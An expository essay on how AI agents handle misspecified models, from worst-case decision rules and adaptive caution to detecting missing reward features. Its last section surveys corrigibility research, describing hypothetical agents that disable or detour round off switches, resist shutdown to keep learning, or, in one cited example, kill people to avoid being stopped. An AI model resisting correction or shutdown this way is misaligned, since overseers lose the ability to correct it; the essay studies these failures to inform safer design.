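Each hypothesis assigns one of these sets to every action. A hypothesis is true if the real probabilities always lie inside the set. The probabilities can change within the set from day to day, even in response to the agent's past actions. Several hypotheses can be true at once. An agent that is sure of one hypothesis chooses the action with the best worst case.

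Suppose an assistant orders ice cream each day before it finds out which flavour the customer wants. The right flavour is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. The assistant can also order nothing, which is worth 0.

| Chance that she wants vanilla | Vanilla at worst | Chocolate at worst | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 60% | 0.2 | −0.2 | Vanilla |
| Anywhere from 55% to 65% | 0.1 | −0.3 | Vanilla |
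| Anywhere from 40% to 90% | −0.2 | −0.8 | Nothing |

Data can refute one of these hypotheses, but can't narrow the set of probabilities it allows. Even after a customer has wanted vanilla on 60% of days for years, the hypothesis in the last row still fits the data and still allows the chance to be 40% tomorrow.

### Does worst-case choice paralyse?

The last row also illustrates the usual objection to this way of choosing. If the real chance is 60%, the assistant could earn 0.2 a day by ordering vanilla, but it never orders anything. The wider the set, the more likely it is that every action except doing nothing turns out badly under some possibility in the set. If doing nothing can also turn out badly, the assistant's choice depends entirely on which action has the mildest worst case among the possibilities it allows for. Pessimistic agents that plan for the worst model in a mixture have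 the same problem.

Appel and Kosoy have a partial answer, which is to let the agent learn which hypotheses it can rely on. They measure its performance against each true hypothesis by

regret = T × (best worst-case reward under the hypothesis) − (total reward the agent actually expects to earn),

where T is the number of decisions and the real environment is the least favourable one that the hypothesis allows. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks to zero.

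If the agent has low regret on every hypothesis, its average reward eventually reaches or exceeds the highest average reward that any true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose the assistant starts with the last two rows of the table as its hypotheses, and the real chance is always 60%. Both hypotheses are true, and the narrower one guarantees 0.1 a day for ordering vanilla. The assistant will average at least about 0.1 a day in the long run, without being told that the chance is 60%. The wide hypothesis paralyses the assistant only if no narrower hypothesis is true.

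To learn which hypotheses hold, their algorithm runs a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market's forecasts whenever they fall outside its set. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits when the market expects more reward than actually arrives. The algorithm sets its forecasts so that the total wealth of the bettors stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can profit for ever, so over time the forecasts must become consistent with every true hypothesis and stop being too optimistic. With 1,000 hypotheses, the sum of the squared forecasting errors stays below about 11 with 95% probability, however many decisions the agent makes. (Each error here is a distance between 0 and 1.)

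Appel and Kosoy proved that in two broad kinds of problem, regret can grow as slowly as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. In one, an agent repeatedly plays through episodes with a fixed list of situations and actions, and the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). After a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. But they say their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a fast one can do as well.

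Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes another use of these sets. An agent can merge many detailed situations into a few coarse ones and use a set of probabilities to cover everything the coarse description leaves out. It can then ignore the details and still have a guarantee about its performance. A value learner might ignore a person's reasons in the same way, and assume only that she picks the flavour she prefers at least 60% of the time.

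The designer still has to make the sets wide enough. If the assistant assumes that a chocolate lover always buys chocolate at least 60% of the time, the empty shop will lead it to reject the truth. If it allows that she might buy vanilla every time, it will stay undecided in that shop, which is correct. But then it can never rule out, in any shop, that a customer who always buys vanilla prefers chocolate.

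A more basic limitation is that Appel and Kosoy's agent knows its reward function. It is unsure only about what will happen, and it can calculate the reward once it sees the outcome. A value learner doesn't know how good an outcome is for the person. The assistant in the table can apply the theory because it finds out each day whether it ordered the right flavour, but an agent serving the polite diner never finds out what she really thought of the meal.

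### Caution that grows when models fail

Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, gives a different answer to the paralysis objection. His agent becomes more cautious the worse its models have explained the past. The rule comes from economics, where a central bank might use several models of inflation without believing any of them is exactly right.

The agent updates its beliefs over its models by ordinary Bayes. It then scores each action by

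Σ P(model q | data) · min over p of { E_p[reward] + D(p, q)/λ },

where the sum runs over the models. For each model q, the agent imagines that the real probabilities p might be less favourable than q predicts, but adds a penalty that grows with their KL divergence from q. The number λ sets how cautious it is. When λ is close to 0, the penalty is so large that the agent simply trusts the model. When λ is very large, it considers the worst outcome that the model treats as possible.

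Lanzani ties λ to the agent's record:

λ = (log-likelihood of the best unrestricted fit − log-likelihood of the best model) / (c · t),

where t is the number of observations so far, and the designer chooses c. The unrestricted fit may use any probabilities from a much broader class, such as the observed frequencies. In the long run, λ approaches the KL divergence of the pseudo-true model divided by c.

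One of his examples is a bet on a coin, which also applies to the assistant that orders ice cream. The assistant has two models, one in which the customer wants vanilla on 90% of days and one in which she wants it on 40%. She actually wants it on 60%. The 40% model has the smaller KL divergence, 0.081 compared with 0.311, so the assistant becomes certain of it. An assistant that maximised expected reward would then order chocolate every day. It would expect to earn 0.2 a day but would lose 0.2, however long this went on, so ordering nothing would have been better.

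Under Lanzani's rule, λ settles at 0.081/c. With c = 0.5, λ is 0.16, and the assistant scores chocolate at 0.12 and keeps ordering it. With c = 0.1, λ is 0.81, the score falls to −0.19, and the assistant orders nothing. The assistant is equally certain of the 40% model in both cases, but it stops acting on that certainty once c falls below 0.2. It still doesn't learn that it should order vanilla. If 60% had been one of its models, λ would have fallen towards zero and it would have ordered vanilla every day.

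Lanzani proved that this combination is possible in a large class of decision problems. For some value of c, the agent satisfies two conditions as closely as we like. Its average reward is at least what it could have guaranteed whatever happened, even if all its models are wrong, and is as high as possible if one of them is right. The main assumption is that the same model fits best whatever the agent does. An expected-reward maximiser can fail the first condition, as the assistant did. An agent that always prepares for the worst of its models can fail the second, because it may keep ordering nothing when ordering vanilla is best under the correct model.

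The speed of adjustment also matters. Lanzani considered agents that react much less to a poor fit, because the ratio of λ to the average shortfall in log-likelihood goes to zero. If such an agent's behaviour settles down, it acts as if it fully trusted its best-fitting models. He also considered agents that react much more strongly, for instance by dividing the total shortfall by √t instead of t. If their models are wrong, these agents grow more cautious without limit and end up planning for the worst outcome that their models don't rule out as impossible, which is the paralysis that critics of worst-case choice have in mind. In some problems, any rule that reacts much faster or much slower than Lanzani's fails one of the two conditions.

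However, the right value of c depends on the problem, and Lanzani gives none that works everywhere. In the ice-cream example, a designer who picked 0.5 would have got no protection. His theory, like Appel and Kosoy's, also assumes that the agent knows how much each outcome is worth.

The agent's caution responds only to how badly its models predict. In the shop with no chocolate, the hypothesis that the customer prefers vanilla predicts her purchases well, with a shortfall of 0.13 per purchase. At c = 0.1, λ is 1.3, but the assistant would stop ordering vanilla for her only if λ were above 2. For the polite diner, a wrong estimate of their opinion predicts the ratings perfectly, so the agent's caution would fall to zero while its estimate stayed a full point too high.

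Even when the models fail visibly, the agent may not stay cautious. Lanzani shows that it can cycle between safe and riskier actions. While it takes a safe action that its models explain well, λ falls, until it is willing to try something riskier. If its models explain the results of the riskier action badly, λ rises and the agent returns to the safe one. He uses this to explain why some central banks have alternated between cautious and aggressive monetary policies. An assistant might similarly order a customer's usual flavour for months, grow confident enough to surprise her with something new, get it wrong several times, and go back to the usual.

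## Noticing that no hypothesis fits, and adding new ones

Bayes' rule compares an agent's hypotheses only with one another, so it can identify the best one without showing whether it fits the data well. For example, the agent that considered only vanilla rates of 40% and 60% could become almost certain of 60% even though that rate fitted the customer's choices badly. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that even robots that track their uncertainty assume that one of their hypotheses is right.

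A robot that finds none of its hypotheses fit can ignore the puzzling input, follow orders or ask for help. It can also add a new hypothesis, but then it has to decide how strongly to believe it.

### Orders that no reward explains

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that receives an order from a person in each round and decides whether to follow it. They proved that if the robot's model is right, acting on its posterior mean estimate of the person's preferences earns at least as much reward on average as following every order, and more unless the person is perfectly rational. As the robot learns what the person wants, it comes to follow only their good orders.

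In each round of the simulations, the robot chose among ten actions, each described by ten random feature values. The reward was a weighted sum of the features. The person knew the weights but gave orders with a β of 0.5, so she made many mistakes. The robot found the weights that made her past orders most probable and took the action those weights favoured. A wrong β would rescale all the weights equally, so it would not change this robot's actions, but it can change the actions of a robot that uses the full posterior.

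Changing the list of features had a larger effect. A robot with missing features obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than if it had followed every order. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than one with the correct list, and still eventually learned to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

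They also gave the robot a way to notice that features were missing. During a trial period, it follows every order. Then, for each order, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone and checks whether they make the ordered action the best one. A robot with all the relevant features will nearly always find such weights. If the check fails too often, the robot keeps obeying every order. Otherwise, it starts acting on what it has learned.

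For example, if an agent's candidate rewards all rise or fall linearly with sweetness, it can't explain why a customer orders the second-sweetest of three ice creams, so one such order is enough to show that something is wrong.

With the first ten orders as a trial period, the robot with this test earned more than the robot without it when features were missing, and did just as well when none were. However, the test can't detect a small gap in the robot's features. If nine unrelated features describe ten actions, for each action there is almost always some set of weights that makes it the best, so a robot that lacks only one of the ten features will pass.

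Another kind of error gets past the test. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a person who repeatedly chooses between a better action and a worse one. The robot's model treats the two as a single action, and the robot always carries out the worse version. During the trial period, either choice counts as that single action, so the robot appears to predict her perfectly, passes the test and then does the worse action forever.

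An ordering system could make this mistake if it used the same product code for vanilla ice cream with and without nuts. It would correctly predict that a customer with a nut allergy wants vanilla, but keep sending her the one with nuts. In Carey's example, the better action could be shutting down. Carey concludes that a system that guards against only some errors in its model will still resist correction when it makes others.

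### A low β as a warning

Bobu and colleagues look for signs of misfit in β, which designers usually fix in advance. Their robot instead infers β together with the reward, just as an agent can infer a person's biases.

If some candidate reward explains what the person did, the robot infers a high β for that reward. If none does, her behaviour looks random under every reward, and the robot's belief shifts to low values of β. At β = 0, every input is equally likely whatever she wants, so her input leaves the robot's prior over rewards unchanged. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β, so the rewards need a fixed scale for values of β to be comparable.

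In the earlier example of the mother who buys ice cream for herself and her daughter, an agent with β fixed at 2 was almost certain after 100 purchases that there was a single buyer with a single favourite. If the agent had also considered β = 0, and started with even odds between the two values, the same purchases would have favoured β = 0 by more than a quadrillion to one. Its odds on the two flavours would have stayed almost exactly even. The agent would have known that neither of its explanations worked, though not that there were two people.

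In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included only the movement's efficiency and the cup's distances from the table and from a laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right reward with a high β from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a feature missing from the model, the robot spread probability across all the rewards and the lowest values of β.

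The warning sometimes failed. With a different starting position, some of the routes that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and from such a route the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The warning could also be a false alarm. The robot's best route for keeping the cup near the table dropped it straight down and then moved it sideways, while most people lowered it gradually. The robot therefore treated a single gradual demonstration as noisy, even though its model included the relevant feature, but it inferred the right reward from all 12 demonstrations together.

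People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it moves. The full calculation is too slow for this, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficient the push was:

β = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the push, and u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the features the robot knows about by the same amount. k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is how much the person minds the effort. Suppose the robot knows only about height, and someone pushes it with 3 units of force downwards and 4 sideways. A push of 3 straight down would have changed the height by the same amount, so the difference in brackets is 25 − 9 = 16. With only 1 unit sideways, the difference would be 1 and the estimate of β would be 16 times as high. Someone who pushes hard sideways probably wants something other than a lower cup.

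The robot compares the estimate with those from earlier pushes, where the researchers knew whether the person was correcting a feature on the robot's list. The less likely it seems that the new push corrects a listed feature, the less the robot changes its weights.

In the main user study, another 12 people corrected the arm in four tasks. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Everyone tried both a robot that estimated β and one that used a fixed β and learned from every push.

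| Effect of estimating β | Robot knew the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the desired behaviour | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Smaller (p = 0.001) |
| Total change in the learned weights | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Smaller (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046). They did not report a significant difference in whether the robot did the task as they wanted (p = 0.348), which makes sense because a robot whose model leaves out the cup's angle can avoid learning the wrong thing from a correction but still can't learn to hold the cup upright. The researchers showed participants the movement they should teach, so the study did not test how the robot would handle people's own varied preferences.

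### Why a lower β is not a lower learning rate

Halving β had the same effect on the ice-cream agent's odds as halving the learning rate η, but the two change the likelihood differently. With a lower inverse temperature β′, the likelihood of choice c is

exp(β′ · r(c)) / Σ exp(β′ · r(c′)),

whereas with a learning rate of η it is

exp(ηβ · r(c)) / [Σ exp(β · r(c′))]^η.

If β′ = ηβ, the numerators are the same, but the normalising terms in the denominators differ. Those terms cancelled when the agent compared a vanilla lover with a chocolate lover, because they were equal for both. Suppose instead that the agent compares a vanilla lover with someone who values both flavours at 0, and the customer buys seven vanillas and three chocolates.

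| Setting | Odds after ten choices, starting from even |
|---|---|
| β = 2, η = 1 | 1.4 to 1 that she doesn't care |
| β = 2, η = 0.5 | 1.2 to 1 that she doesn't care |
| β = 1, η = 1 | 2.2 to 1 that she loves vanilla |

At β = 2, a vanilla lover would rarely choose chocolate in three of ten purchases, so the agent concludes that a buyer who does probably isn't a vanilla lover. Halving the learning rate weakens this conclusion but can't reverse it. Halving β does reverse it, because the agent then expects a vanilla lover to make more mistakes.

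The normalising term is also why an agent can learn β by Bayes' rule but not η. For each value of β, the probabilities of all possible choices add up to 1, so a low β, which predicts random behaviour, gives consistent behaviour a lower likelihood than a high β does. Tempering with η has no normalising term, and raising a probability to a power below 1 makes it larger. An agent that picked the η with the highest tempered likelihood would therefore always choose η = 0, where the likelihood of any data is 1, so Safe Bayes has to use a separate score to choose η.

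### When a wrong model still fits

Letting β vary can remove a warning as well as provide one. In the shop with no chocolate, an agent with β fixed at 2 would eventually be surprised to see the customer buy only vanilla. If the agent can raise β to 4, it expects a vanilla lover to buy vanilla fifty times in a row 40% of the time, so it will conclude that the customer loves vanilla and chooses very reliably. The polite diner's ratings would not cause a warning either.

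Bobu and colleagues say that perhaps the biggest limitation of their method is that, for almost any single input, a flexible space of rewards may contain a hypothesis that explains it. The robot can then mistake a missing feature for a little noise. More data would help if it were varied enough that no wrong hypothesis could explain all of it. This limitation complicates Milli and colleagues' advice to include extra features, because a longer list is less likely to omit a feature that matters but also makes the robot less likely to detect the omission if there is one.

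The method also can't distinguish a missing reward from a wrong model of how people choose. A low β would show the designer that something was wrong in the case of the woman who left a tedious task until the last day, but adding more rewards would not fix the problem.

### Finding the missing feature

Once a robot detects that its features can't explain what someone wants, it needs to learn the missing feature. In work from 2021, Bobu and other colleagues had people teach it directly. For example, someone might guide the robot's arm from a position close to her body to one far away. A neural network learns a score that falls along the route, and the robot adds this score to its list of features. This gives the robot more information about the feature than an ordinary demonstration would, because the person isn't also trying to do the whole task well.

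Sometimes the feature is already on the list, but the person neglected it while teaching. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe someone who concentrates on keeping a mug away from a laptop and pays little attention to how close the mug gets to people. An ordinary update would treat her inattention as evidence that she didn't mind the mug being close to people.

Their robot starts with a diagnosis of which features she taught well, which she neglected and which are irrelevant to the task. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, replaces its belief about the neglected ones with a flat prior, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then shows her pairs of movements and asks which she prefers. Because its remaining uncertainty is mostly about the neglected features, it tends to choose pairs that differ in them. It can also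 tell her which features to concentrate on. Safe Bayes would discount all her demonstrations equally, whereas this robot discards only what they seemed to show about the neglected features.

In simulations, the new prior improved the average result by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with a standard method that also chose its questions carefully. In a study with 12 people, the new prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both helped more than either alone. But the robot in that study was given a correct diagnosis. In the simulations, when the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it threw away good evidence and did worse until the person's answers had replaced that evidence.

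The explanations also had a drawback. When people considered only the neglected feature, their answers didn't teach the robot how to weigh it against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the robot's performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the feature the robot had asked about. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the explanations as the robot learns.

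Their method needs an initial list of candidate features. It could estimate how much a customer minds nuts if nuts were on the list, but it would not detect that nuts mattered if nobody had thought to include them.

### A place for theories nobody has thought of

Philosophers of science have long worked on a more general version of this problem. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for *Salmonella*. She believes 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five tests come back positive. The odds are now 3.2 million to 1 in favour of the careless kitchen. But even a careless kitchen would produce this result only once in 3,125 visits, so she begins to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated.

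Bayes' rule gives her no way to act on this thought, because a hypothesis outside her original list has probability zero and no evidence can raise it. She also could not have listed every hypothesis in advance. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) cites an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam showing that every prior a computer can calculate gives probability zero to some hypothesis a computer can also calculate.

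In 1970, Abner Shimony discussed setting aside a "catch-all" hypothesis, which is that none of the theories proposed so far is true. When someone thinks of a new theory, it takes its prior probability from the catch-all. John Earman later called this "shaving off". Wenmackers and Romeijn define the catch-all as the set of all probability distributions over the evidence that no current hypothesis covers. If the catch-all has prior probability τ, the posterior probability of an ordinary hypothesis H is

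P(H | E) = P(H) · P(E | H) / [Σ P(Hⱼ) · P(E | Hⱼ) + τ · x(E)],

where the sum runs over the ordinary hypotheses and x(E) is the probability of the evidence under the catch-all.

x(E) has no definite value. The catch-all includes theories that made five positive tests certain and theories that made them impossible. To average over them, the inspector would need a weight for every theory, including those nobody has formulated. Suppose she reserved 1% for the catch-all and split the rest evenly between the two kitchens. Depending on x(E), the five positives could leave the catch-all with any probability from 0 to 98%. The odds between the two kitchens don't depend on x(E), so she can work out which of her hypotheses is better, but not how likely it is that both are wrong.

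Wenmackers and Romeijn offer two main ways to manage this. A "vocal" agent keeps τ and x(E) in its formulas as unknown symbols. A "silent" agent leaves them out and reports only probabilities that assume one of its current hypotheses is true. When a new hypothesis arrives, the silent agent gives it some probability p and multiplies the probabilities of the others by 1 − p, which preserves the odds between them.

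The robot that infers β avoids the problem by assuming that behaviour it can't explain is random. This gives it a rough catch-all hypothesis with a definite likelihood. If the inspector did the same, five positives would have a probability of 1 in 32 under her catch-all. The catch-all would then be about twice as likely as the careless kitchen, which is enough to make her suspicious. But contaminated strips make every test positive instead of giving random results, so she can explain the five positives much better once she thinks of contamination. If she gives it a prior of 1%, it ends up 63 times as likely as the careless kitchen.

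### Adding hypotheses without losing the truth

An ordinary Bayesian agent's predictions will almost certainly converge to the truth if its countable list of hypotheses includes the true one. In *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) proved that the open-minded agents Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed lack this guarantee, even after someone has suggested the true hypothesis. Convergence can fail because the agent may keep receiving new false hypotheses that fit the past data too well.

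Suppose a customer chooses between vanilla and chocolate by tossing a coin, and the agent already has this correct hypothesis. After 20 choices, someone suggests that she was bound to make exactly those 20 choices and will pick vanilla next. This new hypothesis gives those choices a probability of 1, while the coin hypothesis gives them a probability of less than one in a million. Even with a prior of one in a thousand, the new hypothesis ends up about 1,000 times as probable as the correct one. If she then picks chocolate, the new hypothesis is refuted, but someone can immediately suggest another that fits all 21 choices, so the agent could go on being confidently wrong forever.

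Sterkenburg and de Heide's solution is to let new hypotheses gain probability only from new data. Their agent treats a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past as well as the agent did. The made-to-measure hypothesis would therefore start with a probability of one in a thousand instead of in the lead. The agent also limits the priors it gives to new hypotheses, as if they were gradually using up a catch-all. Earman had objected that shaving off leaves smaller and smaller probabilities for later theories, but here the limit helps prevent a long series of new hypotheses from crowding out the true one. With both rules, the agent's predictions again converge to the truth once someone has proposed the true hypothesis.

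However, the evidence that inspired a new hypothesis then can't count in its favour, even if the hypothesis is a sensible explanation rather than one made to fit the evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn think it reasonable for the inspector to blame the strips without ordering any more dishes. Under Sterkenburg and de Heide's rule, the contaminated-strips hypothesis would start at a probability of 1%, and she would need three more positive tests before considering it more likely than a careless kitchen.

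Neither proposal covers when an agent should look for new hypotheses or where to find them. An assistant would still need something like a low β to prompt the search, and a person to suggest that nuts might matter. If that happened after 200 purchases, an assistant following Sterkenburg and de Heide's rule would have to ignore what those purchases suggested about nuts, but it could start to make up for the lost evidence by asking her.

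## Whether lasting uncertainty keeps an agent open to correction

All these methods try to stop an agent from becoming certain of something false. They make it safer only if an unsure agent lets people correct it. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it shuts down when told to, leaves the off switch alone, and builds only agents that do the same. The case for getting this behaviour from uncertainty has four premises:

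1. The agent is unsure how good its actions are for the person.
2. It believes that her corrections depend on how good they are.
3. It expects to gain more from a correction than it loses by waiting for one.
4. All this stays true for as long as people might need to correct it.

An agent that maximises expected reward will then wait for her decision, as in the off-switch game. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats a caveat from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that if the agent can get the same information another way, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

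### Being unsure about the wrong thing

An agent can be unsure what someone wants and still be certain of something false that matters more. Carey showed this with a series of small games, which we can retell with ice cream. An agent can serve a plain scoop, worth 1 to the customer, or a scoop with nuts, worth 2 if she has no allergy and −50 if she has one. Half of all customers have the allergy, and the agent doesn't know whether this one does. The correct formula for the value of the scoop with nuts is 2 − 52θ, where θ is 1 if she has the allergy and 0 if she doesn't. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer made a sign error and the agent uses 2 + 52θ instead.

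An agent with the error thinks that nuts are worth 54 to an allergic customer and 2 to anyone else. Both numbers are above 1, so it serves nuts whatever the customer says. It learns nothing from her protests, because under its formula anyone who asks for the plain scoop is making a mistake, allergic or not. In 5% of games, the agent has the error and the customer has the allergy, so she loses 50. Even if she always gives the best possible instructions, the average result is −1.05.

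Adding an off switch changes nothing if the agent decides whether to obey it, because the faulty agent expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down. If programmers instead hard-code the agent to obey, the customer can always ask for the plain scoop and shut down any agent that reaches for the nuts. She gets 1 from the 90% of agents that work and 0 from the rest, an average of 0.9.

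However, the agent may find a way to avoid the situation in which she can press the button. Carey tried several ways to remove its reason for doing so:

| Change to the hard-coded agent | What a faulty agent does | Average value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| It can take a detour round the button | Takes the detour | Negative |
| It also gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working agent | 0 |
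| It gets what it expected from carrying on, and the detour costs a little | Shuts down | Positive |
| It gets what it expected from carrying on, and the detour gains a little | Takes the detour | Negative |

The payment in the last two rows is a version of a proposal called utility indifference. It fails as soon as the agent finds any small benefit in avoiding the button, such as reusing the button's hardware for something else.

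A little doubt about the formula would have protected the customer. Suppose the faulty agent had given the correct formula a 1% chance, and assumed that people order the wrong thing one time in 200. A single request for the plain scoop would have raised the agent's estimate of the chance that nuts would harm her from 0.5% to about 50%, and it would have served the plain scoop. But someone would have had to build that doubt into the agent, and programmers can't list errors they haven't noticed.

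Carey argues that an off switch is for when everything else has failed, so it should not depend on a faultless prior, reward function and list of actions. Carey instead proposes a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify its code. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks that an assistance game could accommodate such a system but does not design one, and the detours show why it would be difficult.

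*The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that an agent in an assistance game is unsure which utility function a person has but assumes she has one. If her preferences depend on how someone asks, or change because of what the agent does, even a very broad prior over reward functions may not include the right answer.

### Whether a correction tells the agent enough

Suppose now that the agent's uncertainty is reasonable. It still has to believe that the person's answers are reliable. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) describes an assistant that is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. The hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so the assistant is 90% sure that she wants it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If she always answers correctly, asking first is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5. If she answers wrongly with probability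 ε, asking is worth

40.5 − 41ε.

Once ε exceeds about 1.2%, the assistant does better to book without asking.

This is consistent with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Neth explains that deferring to someone is different from learning from her, because an assistant that defers gives up the option of hearing "no" and booking anyway. With ε at 2%, deferring is worth 39.7, while hearing Alice's answer and then deciding is worth 40, because the assistant would book regardless of her answer. Good's theorem therefore supports hearing Alice's answer before deciding, but not deferring to it.

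Neth notes that people lie about their preferences, even to themselves, so a designer who told the agent that people never give misleading answers would be giving it a false assumption. According to Neth, an agent that couldn't allow for such lies would do badly at many tasks. It would also draw wrong conclusions whenever someone approved a harmful plan by mistake.

For any error rate above zero, an agent can be confident enough to stop asking, and its prior determines whether it becomes that confident. Neth thinks this undermines the purpose of the off-switch game, which was meant to spare designers from specifying the right reward function. They now have to specify the right prior instead, which is presumably just as hard.

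Good's theorem also assumes that the agent has a single probability for each event and maximises expected utility. Some ways of preserving uncertainty break this assumption and can give the agent a reason to avoid information. Suppose an assistant knows that a customer wants vanilla on 60% of days and chocolate on the rest. The right flavour is worth 1, the wrong one −1 and no order 0, so ordering vanilla has an expected value of 0.2. The assistant could ask her, but it has no idea how likely she is to name the flavour she doesn't want. If she says "vanilla", the chance that she wants it could then be anything from 0 to 1. An assistant that keeps a set of probabilities, updates each one and plans for the worst would order nothing, and the same would happen if she said "chocolate". It can foresee this, so it prefers to order vanilla without asking.

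The theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is often computationally intractable, so real agents will mostly approximate it. Neth argues that a sensible agent would allow for faults in its own updating. For some decisions, such an agent does better to refuse free information.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, studied a robot that learns a person's utilities from the preferences she states. They proved that the robot always stays under her supervision if she is rational. If she makes mistakes, the robot must explicitly represent its uncertainty about her utilities, which rules out reward models that predict only a single number. The hotel example shows that representing this uncertainty isn't sufficient.

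Benavoli and colleagues also found that the usual way of collecting preferences can make people look less reliable than they are. Someone who must choose between two answers she can't compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The robot treats the reversal as a mistake, which gives it less reason to defer to her. They conclude that the robot's model should allow for options that people cannot compare.

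### What it costs to wait

The original off-switch game lasts one round, so a robot that shuts down gives up only the action it has just proposed. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave extended the game to many rounds. Suppose there are 100, and the person rejects the robot's first proposal and tells it to shut down. The robot learns that the proposal was bad, but it can stay on, do nothing for the rest of the round, and propose something else in the next. If the second proposal has a 10% chance of being worth 1 per round, and the person will reject it otherwise, staying on has an expected value of 9.9 over the remaining 99 rounds. Shutting down is worth 0, so the robot disobeys.

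Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the robot on. If she chooses shutdown anyway, a robot that trusts her judgement can infer that none of its other proposals would be worth trying.

Long plans are hard to evaluate, so the robot has less reason to trust the human's judgement of them. It could ask about one small step at a time, but that would take many more questions. In the off-switch example, when the robot was 90% sure that an action was good, asking raised the expected reward from 4 to 9. If the same protection required 100 questions and each reduced the reward by 0.1, the robot would lose 10 to gain 5, and it would do better not to ask. A commenter on the post also doubted that small steps are always easy to judge. Someone could approve every bit that an AI sends over the internet without understanding what the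 message will do.

Gleave prefers an assistant that asks only when it is unsure to one that asks before every minor action, provided that its uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that it is right as often as it expects to be. Such an agent can also take the stakes into account. At 99.9% confidence and with a possible loss of 50, the off-switch robot did not ask, because the penalty for asking was 0.1 and the expected benefit was only 0.05. If the possible loss is 10,000, the expected benefit is almost 10, and the robot asks.

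This seems a better aim than making an agent as uncertain as possible, but calibration is an average over many decisions, so an agent could be well calibrated on a thousand ice-cream orders and still be badly wrong about something it has never done before. Neth warns that a single failure to defer could be irreversible, and borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. In the example, an agent finds a way to stop climate change that will permanently turn the sky orange, and goes ahead without asking because it is confident that people would accept this.

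Freedman and Gleave are less worried about how bad such failures would be. When their robots disobeyed, they typically paused or waited for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the plan the person had just rejected. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and studying how much disobedience is safe.

### When there is nothing left to learn

An agent with good reasons to defer today may lose them as it learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. In Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an AI has three candidate goals and is pursuing the first when its programmers reach for the off switch. The AI concludes that the first goal is wrong and that the other two are equally likely.

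Suppose an AI is choosing between two goals that it thinks are equally likely to be right. It would achieve 100 by pursuing the right goal and 0 by pursuing the wrong one, while people would achieve 60 without its help. Shutting down is therefore better than guessing or dividing its efforts evenly, each of which is worth 50 on average. But the AI could achieve almost 100 by avoiding shutdown, studying people until it knew which goal was right, and then pursuing that goal. It has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain because it expects to learn the right goal later.

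This might be acceptable if one of the candidate goals is what people want. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that is unsure only about which colour of paperclip people prefer. When people try to shut it down, it asks for their favourite colour, kills them, and fills the universe with paperclips of that colour.

A designer might respond by making the uncertainty permanent, but this creates a dilemma. If the AI believes that people's behaviour depends on the true goal, it can learn the goal by watching them. If it believes that their behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, it has no reason to leave decisions to them. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it averages over whatever uncertainty remains and maximises

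Σ P(i) · Uᵢ,

where P(i) is the probability of goal i and Uᵢ is the utility function for that goal. This is a fixed reward function, so the AI acts just as it would if it had been certain of that function from the start.

For example, the agent that could never become more than 70% sure that a customer wasn't contrary would order vanilla every day and have no reason to ask her about it, because her answer couldn't change the order. The agent with a capped posterior may still be unsure after thousands of purchases, but one request hardly changes its odds, so her answer would rarely change what it ordered and it would have little reason to ask. Uncertainty can keep an agent open to correction only if a person's answer can reduce it.

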